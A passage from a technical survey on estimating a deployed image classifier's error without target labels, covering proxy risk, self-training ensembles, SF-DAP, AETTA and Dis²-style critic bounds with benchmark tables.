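A low *J* does not guarantee a good check model. Chuang and colleagues give an example with two classes of points in a plane, where source and target do not overlap and the class frequencies differ slightly. A very flexible encoder can map the points so that the target features match the source features exactly, but with the two classes swapped. *J* is then zero and the target error is 100%. A linear encoder cannot do this. Its lowest *J* is slightly above zero, and its target error is then as low as possible.

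Real networks show a milder version of the same problem. Chuang and colleagues ran one test with MNIST as the source and MNIST-M, which has the same kind of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, as the target. As they added layers to the encoder, the target error fell and then rose, ending 19.8 points above its lowest value. With house numbers as the source and MNIST as the target, the rise was 8.8 points. The size of the predictor mattered much less.

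Moving the boundary between the encoder and the predictor changed the target error by up to 19.5 points, even with the total number of layers fixed. Chuang and colleagues chose the boundary without labels by using a second set of check models. For each possible boundary, they searched for the model that disagreed most with the second set, then picked the boundary for which this largest disagreement was smallest. The chosen boundary was close to the best one and depended little on the design of the second set. However, this procedure requires the second set to contain a good model, which is the same assumption the method started with.

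### How accurate proxy risk was

Chuang and colleagues compared proxy risk with difference of confidences and with a classical bound from domain adaptation theory, using 12 pairs of digit datasets and six pairs from Office-31, the collection of object pictures. The bound adds to the source error a divergence, which is the largest change, from source to target, in the disagreement between any two models of a given class. They left out the bound's third term because it requires target labels. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points, with the correlation between estimated and true error in brackets.

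| Models whose error is wanted | Proxy risk | Divergence bound | Difference of confidences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on source only | 7.3 (0.880) | 45.0 (0.585) | 40.6 (0.103) |
| Objects, trained on source only | 3.4 (0.995) | 28.1 (0.945) | 10.6 (0.551) |
| Digits, adapted to the target | 4.3 (0.957) | 12.4 (0.693) | 24.2 (0.273) |
| Objects, adapted to the target | 2.1 (0.986) | 11.4 (0.932) | 8.8 (0.459) |

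The bound was usually far too high because it allows for the worst pair of models, whether or not *f* is one of them. Proxy risk removes much of this overestimation by considering only disagreements with *f* itself and only models that pass the test on *J*. The confidence-based estimate was far too low.

The estimates are still somewhat pessimistic because the method looks for the largest disagreement. In their own tests, Chen and colleagues found that proxy risk tended to overestimate the error. But removing the search for disagreement lowered the F1 score for finding individual mistakes on the digits from 0.844 to 0.812. Chen and colleagues also saw estimates within about 10 points of the truth from check models that were wrong on more than 60% of the target. Such check models are poor substitutes for the labels, so the estimates must be accurate because repeated and new mistakes cancel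 out, or because the two models give different wrong answers.

### Self-training ensembles

Chen and colleagues replace the single check model with an ensemble, meaning several models that vote, and train it in rounds.

1. Train *N* models on the labelled source data. From the second round on, also train them on a set *R* of pseudo-labelled target inputs, with a smaller weight.
2. Let the models vote on every target input.
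3. Flag each input on which the majority differs from *f*.
4. Replace *R* with the flagged inputs, each labelled with the majority's answer.
5. After *T* rounds, take the share of flagged inputs as the estimate of *f*'s error.

Unlike ordinary self-training, this method labels only *f*'s suspected mistakes, and it always gives them a different label from *f*'s. These labels can be wrong, because the new ensemble only has to keep disagreeing with *f* on those points.

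The rounds help because the first ensemble misses some of *f*'s mistakes. With MNIST as the source and MNIST-M as the target, about 94% of the pseudo-labels were correct in each round, and training on them raised the ensemble's accuracy from 89.56% to 94.53% over three rounds. *f* was right on only 27.19% of the images. The next table shows how the estimates changed on three digit pairs and three Office-31 pairs. In the Office-31 pairs, Amazon refers to product photographs and the other two sources are cameras.

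| Source → target | True error | First ensemble | After self-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 72.81% | 66.95% | 72.50% |
| MNIST → USPS (postal digits) | 32.44% | 29.70% | 31.79% |
| MNIST-M → USPS | 39.96% | 30.24% | 35.72% |
| Amazon → DSLR | 23.69% | 19.48% | 21.89% |
| DSLR → webcam | 4.03% | 4.15% | 4.91% |
| Amazon → webcam | 27.04% | 25.66% | 29.43% |

Self-training raised the estimate in all six cases, which improved it in the first four but moved it further from the true value in the last two. The loop cannot detect when it has already flagged enough.

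### Three conditions and a theorem

Chen and colleagues prove that the loop works under three conditions, which describe a model drawn at random from the ensemble.

- **A.** On inputs that *f* gets right, the model errs with probability at most ν.
- **B.** On inputs already flagged, it agrees with *f* with probability at most γ.
- **C.** On *f*'s remaining mistakes, the ensemble is either right with high probability or diverse, meaning that two models drawn from it give different answers with an average probability of at least σ².

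The proof uses a slightly different rule, which flags an input if the share of models that agree with *f* is below a threshold τ. By condition A, at most a fraction ν/(1 − τ) of *f*'s correct answers get a flag. By condition B, at most a fraction γ/τ of the flagged inputs lose their flag in the next round. If two random models differ on an input with probability *s*, no class, including *f*'s answer, can have more than $\sqrt{1-s}$ of the votes. With a suitable τ and by condition C, each round therefore flags at least a fraction σ²/4 of the mistakes that the previous round missed.

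The set of flagged mistakes therefore grows until the gains no longer exceed the losses. Writing *e* for *f*'s true target error, the theorem says that for any δ between 0 and σ²/4, the loop needs at most 1/δ rounds (rounded up) to reach an estimate that differs from *e* by no more than

$$\max\left\{\frac{\nu}{1-\tau}(1-e),\ \kappa e\right\}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\frac{\gamma}{\tau}\left(1+\frac{\nu}{1-\tau}\cdot\frac{1-e}{e}\right)}{\frac{\sigma^2}{4}-\delta+\frac{\gamma}{\tau}}.$$

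The first term limits the false flags and the second limits the missed mistakes.

For MNIST and MNIST-M, Chen and colleagues measured ν = 3.39%, γ = 0.73% and σ² = 26.58%, and described the theorem's conditions as roughly satisfied. With these values and the best choice of τ and δ, the theorem limits the estimate's error to about 9 points, and the bound requires at least 16 rounds. In practice, the estimate was only 0.3 points off after three rounds. The theorem explains why the number of flags should move towards the number of mistakes, but not why the estimates were this accurate.

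It also places no explicit condition on the shift, but its conditions on the ensemble contain an implicit one, so it does not avoid the impossibility results. Suppose that every even point in the second section's example has true label 1. If all the ensemble's members predict 0 on those points, the ensemble is neither right nor diverse there, so condition C fails. Measuring ν or checking condition C requires target labels.

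The number of classes also affects whether the vote can reveal a mistake by *f*. With 186 animal species, models that do not recognise an animal can give many different wrong answers, and the majority may well differ from *f*'s answer. The tumour classifier has only two classes, so when *f* is wrong, the majority differs from it only if most of the models are right. Diversity alone therefore cannot reveal the tumour classifier's mistakes under the voting rule.

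### Two ways to build the ensemble

The loop works with any kind of ensemble, and Chen and colleagues tested two kinds. In the random-initialisation version, the models start from different random weights and train on source data. Each then trains for one more epoch (one pass through the data) on the source data and *R* together. *R* is empty in the first round, so this version begins as the seed comparison from the third section, with the ensemble's vote replacing the single second model.

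The representation-matching version starts from one domain-adapted model and continues training it with a loss that combines the errors on source data, the errors on *R*, and the distance between source and target features. The ensemble consists of the copies saved after each epoch. This version uses the target data more, but all the ensemble's members come from a single training run.

The tests covered 59 pairs of source and target data. The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points for *f* with a standard architecture. CIFAR-10-C is a corrupted version of CIFAR-10, used here at the highest level of corruption.

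| Data | Pairs | Average confidence | Proxy risk | Random initialisation | Representation matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 12 | 40.4 | 8.5 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| Office-31 | 6 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 5.1 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 19 | 35.3 | 5.3 | 14.9 | 2.2 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 10 | 38.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 12 | 29.0 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

Representation matching was best on four of the five groups. Its results also varied less than those of proxy risk, with a standard deviation across pairs of 2.0 points on the digits, compared with 14.2. Across six architectures for *f*, its average error on the digits ranged from 2.0 to 4.7 points.

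On the digits and CIFAR-10-C, F1 rose as Chen and colleagues added models to the vote and ran more rounds, starting from one of each. They settled on five models and five rounds, but used 20 models for the Amazon reviews. Large changes to the weight on *R* or to the flagging rule had little effect. An explicit threshold of 0.5 gave an average error of 2.6 points on the digits, compared with 2.3 for the majority vote.

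### What changing class frequencies do to matched features

Random initialisation performed best only on the wildlife images. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results of representation matching and proxy risk there to differences in the proportions of animals at different camera sites.

Suppose half the source images show deer and half show foxes, while 80% of the target images show deer. If a check model's features have exactly the same distribution on both sets, it must label the same share of images "deer" in each. Exact matching therefore forces a model that is perfect on the source to label only half the target images "deer", so at least 30% of the target images must be deer mislabelled as foxes. The same problem would arise at a hospital where tumours are more common than in the training data.

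The measured accuracies fit this account. The table compares *f* with the representation-matching ensemble on some of the pairs.

| Source → target | Accuracy of *f* | Accuracy of ensemble | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 27.19% | 93.99% | 0.1 points |
| MNIST → USPS | 67.56% | 92.53% | 0.7 points |
| iWildCam, target set 1 | 46.40% | 39.66% | 2.0 points |
| iWildCam, target set 2 | 46.90% | 42.73% | 3.4 points |
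| iWildCam, target set 9 | 34.01% | 24.50% | 3.8 points |

On the wildlife images, adaptation made the ensemble worse than *f*, but the estimates were within 4 points. Chen and colleagues attribute the accuracy of the estimates to the ensemble's diversity.

The individual flags were much less impressive. On target set 9, where *f* errs on 66% of the images, their F1 score was 0.787, slightly below the 0.795 that flagging every image would have scored.

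A user has to choose between random initialisation and representation matching in advance, and Chen and colleagues say that this takes some prior knowledge of the data. The wrong choice can make the estimate much less accurate. On the corrupted images, random initialisation was off by 14.9 points, compared with 2.2 for representation matching.

### Estimating error without the source data

All these methods need the labelled source data. A hospital that buys a classifier may never receive the images it was trained on, because they are confidential or too large to store. *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2023) builds the second model from only *f* and the unlabelled target images.

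They first tried a simple labeller. For each class, it averages *f*'s features over the target images, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to that class, to get a prototype. Each image then gets the label of the prototype it most resembles. Across 192 networks trained on the Amazon images of Office-31, the rate of disagreement between these labels and *f*'s predictions differed from the true error by an average of at most 9.35 points on each new camera.

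The full method, SF-DAP, adapts *f* itself. It freezes the last layer and retrains the encoder until the predictions are confident on each image but spread evenly over the classes. It also trains the network to label a heavily distorted copy of an image with the prototype label of a lightly distorted copy. On six standard adaptation tasks, this raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 93.8%.

The adapted model *g* starts as a copy of *f*, so it can keep some of *f*'s mistakes. To compensate, Lee, Woo and colleagues show *g* a slightly altered image. They look for the small change *r*, no larger than a set size, that alters *g*'s output the most, and they estimate the error as

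$$P_{x\sim T}\left[\hat y_f(x) \ne \hat y_g(x+r)\right].$$

The change makes no difference when *g*'s prediction is confident, but it can push an image near the boundary between two classes across it and create a disagreement. The allowed size of the change grows with *g*'s uncertainty about the image, the difference between the outputs of *f* and *g*, the number of classes, and the contrast of the target images relative to the source. On Office-31, these adjustments cut the average error from 4.72 points to 2.51.

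Lee, Woo and colleagues also re-ran the older methods on 63 pairs of datasets. The table shows mean absolute error in percentage points. Seed disagreement, the method of Jiang and colleagues, does not train on the target.

| Data | Seed disagreement | Proxy risk | Random initialisation | Representation matching | SF-DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 27.80 | 9.63 | 9.50 | 11.33 | 2.15 |
| Office-31 | 9.79 | 4.64 | 8.69 | 2.73 | 2.51 |
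| Office-Home | 37.52 | 8.75 | 12.13 | 3.66 | 4.98 |
| VisDA (computer-drawn to real objects) | 29.31 | 8.90 | 7.50 | 4.41 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 2.99 | 10.47 | 3.20 | 2.17 | 3.06 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 6.33 | 26.34 | 5.84 | 1.90 | 3.28 |

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, training on the target data was barely better than using a new random seed. It helped a lot on the other kinds of shift, which a test on corrupted images alone would not have shown. On Office-Home, it cut the error from 37.5 points to less than 5.

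Averaged over all 63 pairs, SF-DAP and representation matching both had an error of 3.33 points. But representation matching was off by 11.33 points on the digits, five times as much as in Chen and colleagues' own tests. The two studies used different networks and different pairs, and the second included the hard shift from MNIST to house numbers. An average error of 2 points on one benchmark clearly doesn't guarantee a similar error on another.

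SF-DAP's own weakness is the size of the change *r*. A larger change can create more disagreement, and no theory connects the right size to the error of *f*. Lee, Woo and colleagues justify the adjustment for the number of classes by its effect on accuracy in their experiments, so the formula may suit these benchmarks better than others. Their training step also spreads predictions evenly over the classes, which is wrong when some classes are rare. They report good results on uneven data, but the 63 pairs did not include the wildlife images.

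### Borrowing a model instead of retraining one

A large general-purpose model can also provide predictions to compare with *f*'s. Li, Zhao and colleagues, whose 2026 comparison appeared in the first section, use CLIP, a model trained on a wide variety of captioned images, without retraining it. Their method, FRAP, first rescales CLIP's class probabilities to match *f*'s on the target as closely as possible. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model, and scores each input by how well *f*'s prediction matches the average. It counts an input as an error if the score falls below a threshold set using labelled source data.

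The average error over 18 combinations of dataset and shift was 6.53 points. The next best method, which compares distributions of confidence, averaged 6.72 points. Replacing CLIP with a different general model raised the error to 7.32. The comparison did not include proxy risk or self-training ensembles.

Mixing *f* into its own reference also weakens the check when *f* is confidently wrong, which is when the check matters most. Suppose *f* is 95% confident in a wrong answer and CLIP gives the right one a probability of 60%. *f* then gets 61% of the weight, and the average still gives the wrong answer a probability of at least 58%. None of the ten datasets was medical, so the results do not show whether CLIP is accurate enough on lymph-node slides to correct a tumour classifier.

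### Models that adapt while in use

So far *f* has stayed frozen. In test-time adaptation, the deployed model keeps training on each new batch of unlabelled data. The error to estimate is then that of the current, adapted model, and it changes from batch to batch.

Such a model can collapse, assigning nearly everything to a few classes with high confidence. According to *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), any model that trains on its own noisy predictions eventually collapses. On a long stream of changing corruptions, one popular method was 43.24% accurate at the easiest level and 0.32% accurate at the hardest.

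Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024), in *AETTA*, found that disagreement between the current model and its version from before the last update is close to useless as an estimate of error. Successive versions are nearly the same model, so they agree on almost everything, right or wrong. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, the estimate was off by 67 points.

AETTA instead compares the current model with ten copies of itself in which dropout has switched off random parts of the network. If the copies behave like independently trained models and are calibrated as a group, their average disagreement with the model equals its error, by the same argument that Jiang and colleagues made for random seeds. Collapse destroys the calibration, because a collapsed model stays confident even with parts missing. AETTA corrects for this by measuring how evenly the predictions in a batch spread over the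 classes:

$$\text{estimated error} = \left(\frac{E_{\max}}{E}\right)^{3} \times \text{disagreement}.$$

Here *E* is the entropy of the average class probabilities in the batch, and $E_{\max}$ is its value when all classes are equally common. If a model splits a batch evenly between two of ten classes, its disagreement is multiplied by 37, so 2% becomes 73%.

The next table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, averaged over six adaptation methods run on 15 kinds of corruption in sequence.

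| Data | AETTA | Average confidence | Previous version | SF-DAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 6.00 | 15.27 | 23.87 | 20.45 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 5.74 | 40.71 | 54.41 | 17.16 |
| ImageNet, corrupted | 9.24 | 19.71 | 66.93 | 15.18 |

SF-DAP performed poorly because it estimates the error of the original model, but here it was used to estimate the error of the adapted model.

The correction treats an uneven batch as a sign of failure, but a batch can be uneven even when the model works well. If a batch contains only five of the ten classes, in equal numbers, the correction nearly triples the disagreement of a model that is working perfectly. These benchmarks mix the classes evenly, but in a clinic that sees mostly healthy patients, AETTA could report a high error even if the model is accurate.

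Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset a model to its original state. They reset it after a sustained fall in estimated accuracy or when the estimate dropped below a fixed level. This raised average accuracy by 11.7 points, compared with 8.7 points from resetting exactly when the corruption changed. But nearly all the gain came from two adaptation methods that had been collapsing. For three of the other four, the resets lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 points because they discarded useful adaptation.

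### Adaptation can also make error easier to predict

Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that adapting networks to the target can make the method of Baek and colleagues work where it had failed. That method estimates accuracy from a line fitted to agreement rates, but on the tumour images the rates did not lie on a line until the networks adapted. Adaptation raised R squared there from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement and from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise, it reduced the average error of the estimates from 11.99 to 2.34.

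A simple model suggests why. Suppose that the features of two classes follow normal distributions with means *μ* and −*μ* and the same covariance Σ. A linear classifier with weights *θ* then has the accuracy

$$\mathrm{acc}_S = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}}\right).$$

If the shift only multiplies the means by *a* and the spread by *s*, the fraction inside the brackets is multiplied by *a*/*s* for every classifier. Applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to the accuracies therefore puts all the classifiers on one line with slope *a*/*s*. If the shift changes the direction of the means or the shape of the spread, the classifiers no longer lie on one line.

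Adaptation seems to remove the second kind of change. For the noisy images, Kim and colleagues used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, to compare the class means on source and target. After adaptation, the similarity rose from 0.69 to 0.99 for the means and from 0.75 to 0.97 for the covariances. The formula predicts a slope of 0.753, close to the measured 0.778. The theory covers only accuracy, and why agreement follows the same line is still unexplained.

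These estimates apply to the adapted networks, so the hospital would still not know the error of its original tumour classifier. It could use the estimates if it were willing to deploy an adapted classifier, and could also use them to choose between adaptation settings. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the models selected this way were within 1 point of the best.

A less demanding goal is to detect when an adapting model has become unacceptably bad. In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) flag inputs on which the model is uncertain and use the share of inputs flagged to calculate a lower bound on its average error so far. They raise an alarm when this bound exceeds the source error by a set margin, 5 points in most of their tests. They designed the monitor to have at most a 20% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

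The alarm did not go off on unshifted images, and it went off within 25 batches under heavy noise. It also detected the collapse of a model when Schirmer and colleagues deliberately caused it by setting the learning rate too high. With methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed because uncertainty gave too loose a limit. It worked once they replaced uncertainty with the distance to the nearest class prototype.

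The guarantee assumes that missed errors offset any increase, from source to target, in flags on correct predictions. This assumption held in nearly all the tests on adapted models, but Schirmer and colleagues could confirm it only because they had the labels.

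## Training a critic to disagree as much as possible

The estimates in the last two sections can be far too low without any warning. A hospital that would rather inspect a good classifier than rely on a bad one needs an upper limit on the error. One way to get it is to train the second model, *g*, to agree with *f* on the source data and disagree with it as often as possible on the target data, rather than to be right on the target. Rosenfeld and Garg call such a model a critic.

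The hospital then treats the critic's predictions as a pessimistic version of the truth. If the real labels are no worse for *f* than the critic's, the error that *f* would have under the critic's labels is an upper bound on its real error. (Proxy risk also looks for disagreement, but only among models that have adapted to the target, and its result is an estimate.)

### From every pair of models to one

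The approach grew out of a classical result in domain adaptation theory. Let $\mathcal H$ be a class of models, such as all linear classifiers. Shai Ben-David and others measured the difference between source and target by the two models in the class whose disagreement rate changes the most:

$$D = \max_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}\left|\mathrm{dis}_T(h,h')-\mathrm{dis}_S(h,h')\right|.$$

For every *f* in the class, this divergence gives the bound

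$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) \le \mathrm{err}_S(f) + D + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\left[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)\right].$$

The proof uses the triangle inequality twice. Let *h*\* be the model that attains λ. The target error of *f* is at most $\mathrm{dis}_T(f,h^*) + \mathrm{err}_T(h^*)$. Moving from target to source changes the disagreement by at most *D*, and the disagreement on the source is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\mathrm{err}_S(h^*)$. Adding these up gives the bound.

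The joint error λ is the lowest total error that a single model in the class could have on source and target, so computing it requires target labels. If the second hospital's pathologists applied a stricter rule for labelling a patch as tumour, no model could match the labels of both hospitals, and λ would be high.

*D* requires no labels, but it is usually so large that the bound is useless. Suppose one model in the class classifies every patch as healthy, and another classifies as tumour only those with the new hospital's stain. The two agree on every source patch and disagree on every target patch, so *D* is 1 and the bound is at least 100%, however good *f* is.

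Neither of those models is *f*, but the proof uses *D* only for the pair *f* and *h*\*. Kuroki, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on Source-guided Discrepancy*, therefore fix one of the two models as the one with the lowest source error. With two classes, they find the other model in three steps.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled source data.
2. Label the source inputs with its predictions and the target inputs with the opposite of its predictions.
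3. Train a second classifier on both sets, giving each set the same total weight.

If the second classifier gets a fraction *a* of these source labels wrong and a fraction *b* of the target labels, the discrepancy is 1 − *a* − *b*. Searching with one model fixed also takes much less computation than searching over all pairs. With the algorithms that Kuroki and colleagues compare, doubling the data multiplies the worst-case running time by about 8 for one fixed model and by about 256 for all pairs.

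A small example shows why the source labels matter. In the target and in the first source, one class lies to the left of the other. In the second source, one class lies mostly above the other. A linear classifier trained on the first source makes no errors on the target, while one trained on the second is wrong 49% of the time. A simpler divergence, which measures only how well a classifier can tell source inputs from target inputs, is 0.69 for the first source and 0.49 for the second, so it wrongly ranks the first as worse. The source-guided discrepancy ranks them correctly, at 0.27 for the first and 0.49 for the second.

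### The Dis² bound

Rosenfeld and Garg's method, Dis², applies the same idea to a frozen *f* with any number of classes. The disagreement discrepancy of two models is

$$\Delta(f,g) = \mathrm{dis}_T(f,g)-\mathrm{dis}_S(f,g).$$

The error of *f* is its disagreement with the true labelling, *y*\*. The generalisation gap is therefore a disagreement discrepancy too, and

$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) = \mathrm{err}_S(f)+\Delta(f,y^*).$$

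Since $\Delta(f,y^*)$ can't be measured, Dis² replaces it with the measurable discrepancy of a critic, $\Delta(f,g)$. It assumes that $\Delta(f,y^*)\le\Delta(f,g)$, so the replacement turns the identity into an upper bound.

The remaining step is to allow for finite samples. Suppose there are $n_S$ held-out source examples and $n_T$ held-out target inputs, and let hats mark the rates measured on them. Then, under the assumption and with probability at least 1 − δ,

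$$\mathrm{err}_T(f) \le \widehat{\mathrm{err}}_S(f)+\widehat\Delta(f,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S n_T}}.$$

The proof writes the first two terms as a sum with one contribution from each example. A target input contributes $1/n_T$ if the models disagree and 0 if they agree. A source example contributes $1/n_S$ if the critic repeats a mistake of *f*, $-1/n_S$ if it contradicts a correct answer, and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded terms can fall below its expected value. It uses the square of each term's range, and the factor of 4 arises because the range is $2/n_S$ for a source example but $1/n_T$ for a target input.

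Take the invented classifier from the second section, which had a source error of 8% and a true target error of 30%. Suppose that a critic disagrees with it on 30% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs, that there are 5,000 held-out examples of each kind, and that δ is 0.01. The sampling term is 0.048, and the bound is

$$0.08 + (0.30-0.05) + 0.048 = 0.378.$$

The true error is indeed below 37.8%. The assumption holds here because the critic's discrepancy of 25 points exceeds the true gap of 22.

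With only 68 target inputs, the sampling term would be about 0.19 and the bound about 52%. Some of the shifts that Rosenfeld and Garg tested have as few as 68 target images, and the large sampling term made the bound far too pessimistic on some of them. The sampling term shrinks as the hospital collects more target images, but with 5,000 source examples it cannot fall below 0.043.

The joint error λ does not appear in this bound because Dis² assumes that one labelling is correct for both source and target. Mishra and Liu drop that assumption and derive a bound that compares *f* with the best joint model instead of the truth and includes λ as an extra term. Since they cannot measure λ, they then set it to zero by assuming a common labelling again.

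### How much the assumption carries

Apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The target error is at most $\mathrm{err}_S(f)+\Delta(f,g)$ exactly when $\Delta(f,y^*)\le\Delta(f,g)$. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge this, but argue that the assumption is useful because people can judge whether it is plausible for a given shift, which is much harder to do for a condition such as calibration on the target.

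They give two reasons to believe it. First, the critic is trained to contradict *f*, but the true labels aren't chosen that way. If the true labels contradicted *f* as much as possible, classifiers would have exactly 0% accuracy on shifted data, which rarely if ever happens. Second, earlier evidence suggests that a linear classifier on a source-trained network's features can often do well on the target. A linear critic can then come close to the true labelling, and training can make it disagree with *f* even more than the true labels do.

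The second reason fails if the true labelling is complicated. In the odd–even example from the second section, with label 1 for every even point, a critic that switches labels at one place on the line can disagree with *f* on at most one more even point than odd points. With 1,000 points of each kind, its discrepancy is at most 0.1%, so the bound is close to zero apart from the sampling term, even though the true error is 100%.

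With target labels, one can check the assumption after the fact. Rosenfeld and Garg did this for shifts with at least 500 target samples, excluding models trained with the domain-adversarial methods described below. They tested whether the true error was far enough below the bound to confirm the assumption with at most a one-in-a-million probability of being wrong. The test confirmed it for 55.7% of the shifts when the critic used the network's features and for 25.7% when it used only the raw class scores. The other cases are undecided, because a true error close to the bound could occur whether or not the assumption holds.

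### Training the critic

The critic is a linear layer on top of the frozen network. It takes either the features from the network's last hidden layer or the raw scores *f* gives to the classes. Training uses the standard cross-entropy loss on source inputs, with *f*'s predictions as labels, but needs a loss that rewards disagreement on target inputs.

Gradient descent cannot use the count of disagreements, so proxy risk used negative cross-entropy. That loss has no lower limit, so a critic can keep reducing it by pushing the probability of *f*'s class towards zero on a few inputs while agreeing on the others. In Rosenfeld and Garg's tests, this loss led to much lower discrepancies than the alternatives.

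Let *k* be the class that *f* predicts, *K* the number of classes and $s_j$ the critic's raw score for class *j*. Rosenfeld and Garg use

$$\ell_{\mathrm{dis}} = \log_2\left(1+\exp\left(s_k-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\ne k}s_j\right)\right).$$

The loss is small when $s_k$, the critic's score for the class *f* predicts, is well below the average of its other scores. If the critic agrees with *f*, then $s_k$ is the highest score and so at least equal to that average, which makes the loss at least 1. The average loss is therefore never below the agreement rate, and reducing it far enough forces the critic to disagree. The loss is also convex in the scores, unlike the earlier ones.

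Training can still miss the critic with the largest discrepancy, and the bound would then be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore train critics from several initialisations and settings and keep the one with the largest discrepancy on held-out data. Mishra and Liu trained 30 critics for each dataset and selected one the same way.

### Accuracy against coverage

Rosenfeld and Garg tested Dis² on 11 image datasets, including the tumour patches, satellite photographs and Living-17. The table covers models trained without domain-adversarial methods, with δ set to 0.01. Errors are in percentage points, and the last column shows the average shortfall across cases where the predicted error was too low.

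| Method | Mean absolute error | Coverage | Average shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12.2% | 11.8 |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30.0% | 8.4 |
| Dis², features | 28.1 | 100% | none |
| Dis², raw scores | 15.0 | 98.9% | 0.1 |
| Dis², raw scores, no sampling term | 8.3 | 75.6% | 7.2 |

On average, ATC's estimates were less than half as far from the true error as those of Dis², but ATC underestimated the error on 70% of the shifts, and by larger amounts as the true error grew. Dis² with raw scores almost never underestimated the error, and it stayed informative even when accuracy fell by as much as 70 points. Without the sampling term, Dis² is no longer a bound but is nearly as accurate as ATC.

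One could make ATC safer by adding a fixed margin to its estimates. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this, choosing the margin on all but one of the datasets and testing it on the one left out. With a margin meant to give 95% coverage, ATC reached 94.4%, with the same mean error as Dis². But in the cases where ATC still failed, it fell short by 8.8 points on average, compared with 0.1 for Dis². Choosing the margin also requires labelled data from other shifts.

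The two main Dis² rows differ in how restricted the critic is. A critic that uses all the features can disagree with *f* in more ways, which makes the bound safer but looser. Restricting the critic tightens the bound, until the critic can no longer match the discrepancy of the true labels. As Rosenfeld and Garg kept fewer of the features' main directions of variation, many of the bounds eventually failed.

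The training run gives some warning of this. A critic with enough freedom quickly learns to agree with *f* on the source, but a heavily restricted one learns slowly, and its agreement sometimes falls along the way. Rosenfeld and Garg scored this by dividing the highest agreement rate reached by the sum of all the rises and falls in the rate up to that point. The score is 1 if agreement never falls and lower otherwise, and it was roughly linearly related to how far the bound lay above or below the true error. It needs no target labels, but they describe it as far from perfect.

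### Features that hide the shift

Coverage fell to 75.0% for models trained with domain-adversarial methods, which make source and target features look the same to a second network.

Any good critic would make such a second network's task easy. One could call an input "source" if *f* and the critic agree on it and "target" if they disagree. With equal numbers of each, this rule is right a fraction

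$$\frac{(1-\mathrm{dis}_S)+\mathrm{dis}_T}{2}=\frac{1+\Delta(f,g)}{2}$$

of the time. The critic in the worked example, with a discrepancy of 0.25, would identify the source of 62.5% of inputs. If training has removed the differences so thoroughly that no such rule is right more than 55% of the time, no critic can have a discrepancy above 0.10.

This limit does not apply to the true labelling, which depends on the images rather than on the features the network kept. For example, no critic could detect a problem with the class-swapping encoder from the previous section. The assumption behind Dis² is therefore least safe for models trained to make its discrepancy small.

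Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this failure from the assumption alone. Even so, Dis² was more reliable on these models than ATC, whose coverage was 18.3%. When they failed, Dis² fell short by 5.3 points on average and ATC by 10.0. Critics that used the full features still had 100% coverage, but their mean error was 19.2 points.

### Where source and target overlap

Some patches could have come from either hospital. Training rewards the critic for agreeing with *f* on such a patch if it is in the source sample and for disagreeing if it is in the target sample. Where such patches are equally common in both samples, agreeing and disagreeing give the same discrepancy. Mishra and Liu argue that this conflict makes training unstable and leads to critics that disagree with *f* more than necessary.

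Their version, called overlap-aware disagreement discrepancy (ODD), uses the domain classifier described in the second section. They multiply each target input's disagreement loss by that classifier's estimate of the probability that the input is from the target. This weighting does little to push the critic to contradict *f* on inputs that look like source data. They leave the source loss unchanged, because reducing both losses would leave the critic without any guidance in the overlap.

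In experiments on 4,000 synthetic datasets of points in a plane, the Dis² critics began to contradict *f* on source data too as the overlap grew, while the ODD critics kept agreeing with it there. For both kinds of critic, the discrepancy outside the overlap was almost identical to the total, so the tighter bound came from choosing a different critic, not from measuring less of the disagreement.

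On a similar collection of image datasets and a set of online comments, again without domain-adversarial models, ODD reduced the mean error with raw scores from 15.3 to 11.9 points. Coverage fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, so about one bound in 15 failed instead of one in 90. When ODD failed and Dis² did not, ODD was only 2.5 points too optimistic on average. This trade may suit a hospital that wants a closer estimate and does not need a guarantee.

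ODD replaces part of the critic's pessimism with the assumption that, where source and target overlap, *f* does no worse on target data than on source data. It also depends on a domain classifier, which may misestimate the overlap. Domain-adversarial features are again a problem because they make source and target look alike even when *f*'s error is high, so ODD applies its assumption to inputs where the assumption fails.

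### Losses that miss the maximum

In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) find that critics may instead disagree too little. They ask whether a loss is Bayes consistent, which here means that with unlimited data and no restriction on the critic, any critic that minimizes the loss also maximizes the discrepancy.

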